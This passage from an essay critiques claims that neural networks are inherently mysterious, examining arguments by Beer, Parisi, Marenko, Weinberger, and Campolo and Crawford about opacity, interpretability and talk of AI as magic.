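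The argument is more convincing as a claim about what the engineers hoped to imitate. They wanted machines that would adapt to the world without instructions, as they thought the nervous system did. The engineer Carver Mead said adaptation "is the whole game". A machine that adapts this way has no plan for people to consult, which is a real difference between a trained network and a conventional program.

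However, people can want a system to adapt without wanting it to be mysterious. Beer quotes Teuvo Kohonen, who dreamed of a "self-organising" system that would help people know more. He imagined using it as a monitoring panel for aircraft, cars and nuclear power stations, so that "you could see immediately what condition the system is in".

Neural networks have gained layers over time. Beer cites the science writer Larry Hardesty, who counted one layer in the networks of the 1960s, two or three in those of the 1980s, and ten, 15 or even 50 in later ones. But language models with tens of billions of parameters still have only dozens of layers, so they have grown mostly in other ways. Beer also thinks the term "hidden layers" suggests mystery, although engineers can inspect these layers like any others. He quotes the journalist Richard Waters, who wrote in 2018 that there was "no way of tracking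 this process" through the layers to find out why a network gives a particular answer. Researchers can now trace the process for some behaviours, though the results are incomplete.

### Whether anyone prized the mystery

The essay quotes no engineer who says that opacity makes a system better, and the people it does quote sound frustrated or suspicious. Cowan wondered whether there was "something fishy" about Taylor's machine. Beer himself reports that uncertainty about neural networks in the 1960s left people sceptical of them, though it should have made the networks more appealing if mystery had been an attraction.

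People sometimes praise AI in the language of magic, but they may admire a result despite not understanding it. A better test would offer customers two systems that perform equally well, one readable and one opaque. If Beer's premise is right, they should prefer the opaque one. Guide Labs, which builds language models that are easier to read, is betting that customers won't prefer the opaque one.

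Beer could drop this premise and keep most of his argument. If people care more about having a machine do a job than about knowing how the machine does it, they will spend their money on automation, and understanding may fall behind. This explanation requires only indifference to how machines work, which is more plausible than a love of mystery.

### From past ignorance to future ignorance

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not follow from them. Inventors often understand their inventions poorly, and later researchers do better. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't show how it works until 1971. Beer also quotes the sociologist Harry Collins, who says that "without huge effort" the exact workings of a neural network can remain mysterious. This leaves open what people could learn with huge effort.

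To support the prediction with the history, Beer would need to show that networks change faster than people learn about them. According to Wehling, the philosopher Jerome Ravetz made a general claim of this kind in the 1980s. He held that scientific knowledge grows exponentially but "relevant ignorance" grows even faster, because science lets people intervene in nature without being able to foresee all the effects.

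Suppose one network relies on 1,000 mechanisms, of which researchers understand 100, and its successor relies on 10,000, of which they understand 500. The researchers then understand five times as many mechanisms as before, but the share they understand has fallen from 10% to 5%, and the number they do not understand has risen from 900 to 9,500. Whether they understand networks "less and less" depends on which of these numbers one means. Nobody has such counts for real networks. The study by inneratom-ai found that larger models use more neurons for each token, but this is an estimate of how much there is to explain and does not measure how much researchers have explained.

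Beer's conclusion is also partly about the influence of AI on people's lives. He mentions a search that found 135,828 patents containing the phrase "neural networks", which is evidence of how widely the technology has spread. But understanding how automated lending affects a town, for example, would require studying its banks and borrowers as well as the software. A transparent network is neither necessary nor sufficient for answering that question.

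Beer could argue that interpretability researchers are working against the priorities of the industry that funds much of their work, though he does not argue that their methods must fail. Evidence against his view would include companies delaying or rejecting capable systems because they cannot explain them, and measurements showing that researchers understand a larger share of each successive model.

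He sums up the history with the phrase "problematic of the unknown", which comes from Taina Bucher, a sociologist of technology. A problematic is a set of connected questions, so the phrase makes no prediction and no experiment could refute it. It would be less useful if the unknowns it covers had little in common, which is a real possibility. Taylor's confusion about his circuits, a company's secrecy and the overlap of features in a language model have different causes and need different remedies. Interpretability researchers could accept the phrase and say that they are working on one of the questions.

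### Parisi on the incomputable

The theorist Luciana Parisi argues that the unknown is part of computation itself. *Nonknowledge in Computation* (Marenko, 2024) quotes her definition of the incomputable as "increasing yet unknown quantities of data that characterize rule-based processing". Parisi draws on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defines a string of digits as random if no program much shorter than the string can produce it. She argues that such patternless data are central to modern computing, and that machines that learn from them are developing an "alien" mode of reasoning.

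In Marenko's summary, a computer reaches the incomputable when its output is greater than its input. By Chaitin's definition, this is backwards. If a 1,000-bit program turns a 1,000-bit input into a million-bit output, the program and input together describe the output in about 2,000 bits, so the output is far from random. For example, a short program can print a million digits of π. The word "incomputable" is also misleading for a trained network's answers, because anyone with the weights can repeat the computation that produced them.

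Parisi's argument is stronger for data from outside the machine, such as a million people's birth dates, which may follow no pattern. But data without a pattern are not necessarily unknowable, since anyone can look up a date in a table.

Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer had learned a trigonometric method, and results like this count against the idea that networks run mainly on patternless data. Parisi could reply that researchers find patterns because they look for them, and that whatever they leave out accounts for the rest of the network's behavior. Researchers can test this by checking whether the pattern alone is enough to produce that behavior. Grandmasters also improved after studying AlphaZero's moves, which is evidence that people can learn from a machine whose reasoning seems alien.

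### Marenko on working with uncertainty

The design theorist Betti Marenko builds on Parisi to propose using uncertainty as a material for design. This is her "third route", since she rejects both the view that predictive algorithms deliver a new kind of truth and what she calls "hysteria about transparency, interpretability, and explainability". She suggests "leaning into the unknowability within AI systems" instead of trying to open the black box.

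Marenko takes her models from outside computing. The medieval scholar Nicholas of Cusa taught "learned ignorance", which means knowing the limits of one's knowledge. The Chinese idea of *wu wei* means acting with the way a situation is developing rather than forcing it. Marenko says that a Western strategist sees the fog of war as an obstacle, whereas a Chinese strategist sees it as a resource. She also has a political aim. Companies profit from predicting what people will do, and she wants people to resist this by keeping the future open.

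Marenko's advice doesn't depend on networks being unknowable, and it isn't evidence that they are. Artists have long used accidents, and a composer who tosses coins gets surprises from a process they fully understand. Marenko also appeals to quantum theory, in which uncertainty is part of the physical world. That has little to do with a network's opacity, since engineers can make a network give the same output every time for the same input.

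Marenko gives no example of a designer who followed the third route, so it is hard to judge how well it works. Someone could test it by giving one group of designers an ordinary image generator and another group the same generator with labelled controls for its internal features. If the second group produced more surprising work, exposing those features would have served her purpose better than leaving them hidden.

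Marenko responds to interpretability researchers that seeking more interpretation risks bringing back the enchantment and determinism it was meant to remove. This advice suits an artist, who may welcome an odd result, better than a loan applicant, who needs to know whether the bank made a mistake. Opacity may also help the companies that Marenko wants people to resist, because a prediction is harder to challenge when nobody can say what it was based on.

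### Weinberger's black box

In an essay for Aeon, David Weinberger, a writer on technology and former philosophy professor, thinks that models are hard to explain because "the world is the real black box". He imagines DeepMetab, a model that is good at predicting how the human body will react to complex combinations of causes, although nobody understands how it does so. Weinberger suggests that people could learn from this instead of just putting up with it, because the model succeeds by relating countless small details that general rules leave out. He also points out that when people complain that they don't know how machine learning works, they admit that it does work.

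In *A Plea for Inexplicability*, Weinberger (2023) gives the example of a coin dropped from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Predicting exactly how long it takes to fall would require accounting for the air stirred up by nearby pigeons and the gravity of distant stars. Physicists leave these out, and their answer is good enough for most purposes. For Weinberger, explanations are tools for particular tasks, and they are always approximate.

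This account of explanation is sensible, but a model's success does not show that its subject is complex. The transformer that learned modular addition was hard to interpret, yet the rule it learned can be stated in one sentence. On the FICO credit data, a decision tree with seven endpoints predicted about as well as a neural network. Two models can also be equally accurate while relying on different information, so not all of a model's complexity can come from the world.

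Another problem with Weinberger's medical example is that a model could predict well for new patients only by finding some regularity, whether or not people can put it into words. He imagines that a pattern of veins in the eye might predict arthritis, but only if 50 other factors in the patient's record have specific values. Even if each factor had only two possible values, there would be 2^50 combinations, or about a quadrillion. Millions of health records would cover almost none of them, so a model that predicts well for new patients must treat a great many combinations alike.

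Weinberger acknowledges that something can be inexplicable only because nobody has yet found the explanation. Testing his view requires comparing complex models with the best simple ones, case by case. It is more plausible for language, where no small model is known to match the large ones, than for credit scoring. It would lose support if researchers could reduce a model like DeepMetab to a few general principles without losing accuracy.

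He sees no conflict between his position and interpretability research, which he accepts can be a powerful tool against bias. He compares his position to wanting to preserve the wilderness without opposing eco-friendly housing. He asks only that people stop treating everything they cannot explain as a failure.

### Who gains from talk of magic

Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford are more interested in what people do with the mystery of deep learning than in where it comes from. *Enchanted Determinism* (2020) describes a way of talking that presents deep learning as magical and beyond present science, yet able to detect people's identities, emotions and character. The title alludes to the sociologist Max Weber, who described the modern world as disenchanted because people believed they could in principle master everything by calculation. Even experts call deep learning magic, although it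 is a form of calculation.

Campolo and Crawford discuss AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 as one example. A reporter for *Wired* called one of the program's moves beautiful and wrote of machines' "moments of genius". Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, later compared the play of its successor AlphaZero to "chess from another dimension". Campolo and Crawford argue that such language makes systems seem beyond understanding, regulation and responsibility, although companies build and profit from them.

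The danger is greater when the system judges people. Given one picture of each person, the network that guessed sexual orientation from dating-site photographs was right for 81% of men and 71% of women, whereas human judges were right for 61% and 54%. Its developers wrote that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive or interpret. Campolo and Crawford object that the accuracy figures took the place of an explanation. They also point out that the study included only white people and recognised only two sexual orientations.

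If a system is both accurate and beyond explanation, its makers can take credit for the accuracy and answer complaints by saying they could not have known. *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (2024) similarly argues that obscure terminology lets developers claim great power for their systems without responsibility or control. The legal article *Smoke & Mirrors* (Thomasen and Kellen, 2025) also connects claims of magic with efforts to avoid legal or moral responsibility.

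Campolo and Crawford show convincingly that people talk this way, but they do not describe a case in which a court or regulator excused a developer because of it. Such cases would support their argument, and rulings that held developers liable for opaque systems would weaken it. The law already has a principle for people who avoid finding out about their own illegal acts. McGoey says it is informally known as the "ostrich instruction" and is one reason executives of the energy company Enron were convicted, though she regards Enron as a fairly isolated case.

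Describing deep learning as magic does not always serve its developers. Google researchers Ali Rahimi and François Chollet criticized practices in their own field by comparing them to "alchemy" and "magic spells". The computer scientist Stuart Russell called deep learning "still a kind of magic" but said that researchers were beginning to understand it. When developers admit ignorance, their words alone do not show whether they are inviting research or evading blame.

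A plain description that avoids calling a system magic can also hide what people do not know about it. Campolo and Crawford write that AlphaGo conducted "a pattern analysis of every possible move". But Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, so no program can examine every line of play. AlphaGo's networks picked out the few lines worth examining, and it was hard to explain how they did so.

Campolo and Crawford, unlike Beer, respond directly to interpretability researchers. They warn that explanations tend to come after a prediction, and perhaps only after someone has been harmed. They also doubt that the features that most affect a network's output will mean much to people. They base this doubt partly on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network fail. In one case, an image classifier confidently labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after researchers added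 a pattern too faint for people to notice.

Since 2020, researchers have met some of these objections by testing their explanations before relying on them. Campolo and Crawford also ask "interpretability for whom?", which these tests do not answer. A circuit diagram might help an engineer correct a lending model but be useless to an applicant who wants to contest a refusal. A company could even have a complete explanation of its model and keep it secret, in which case the applicant's ignorance would result from the company's decision, whatever the size of the network.
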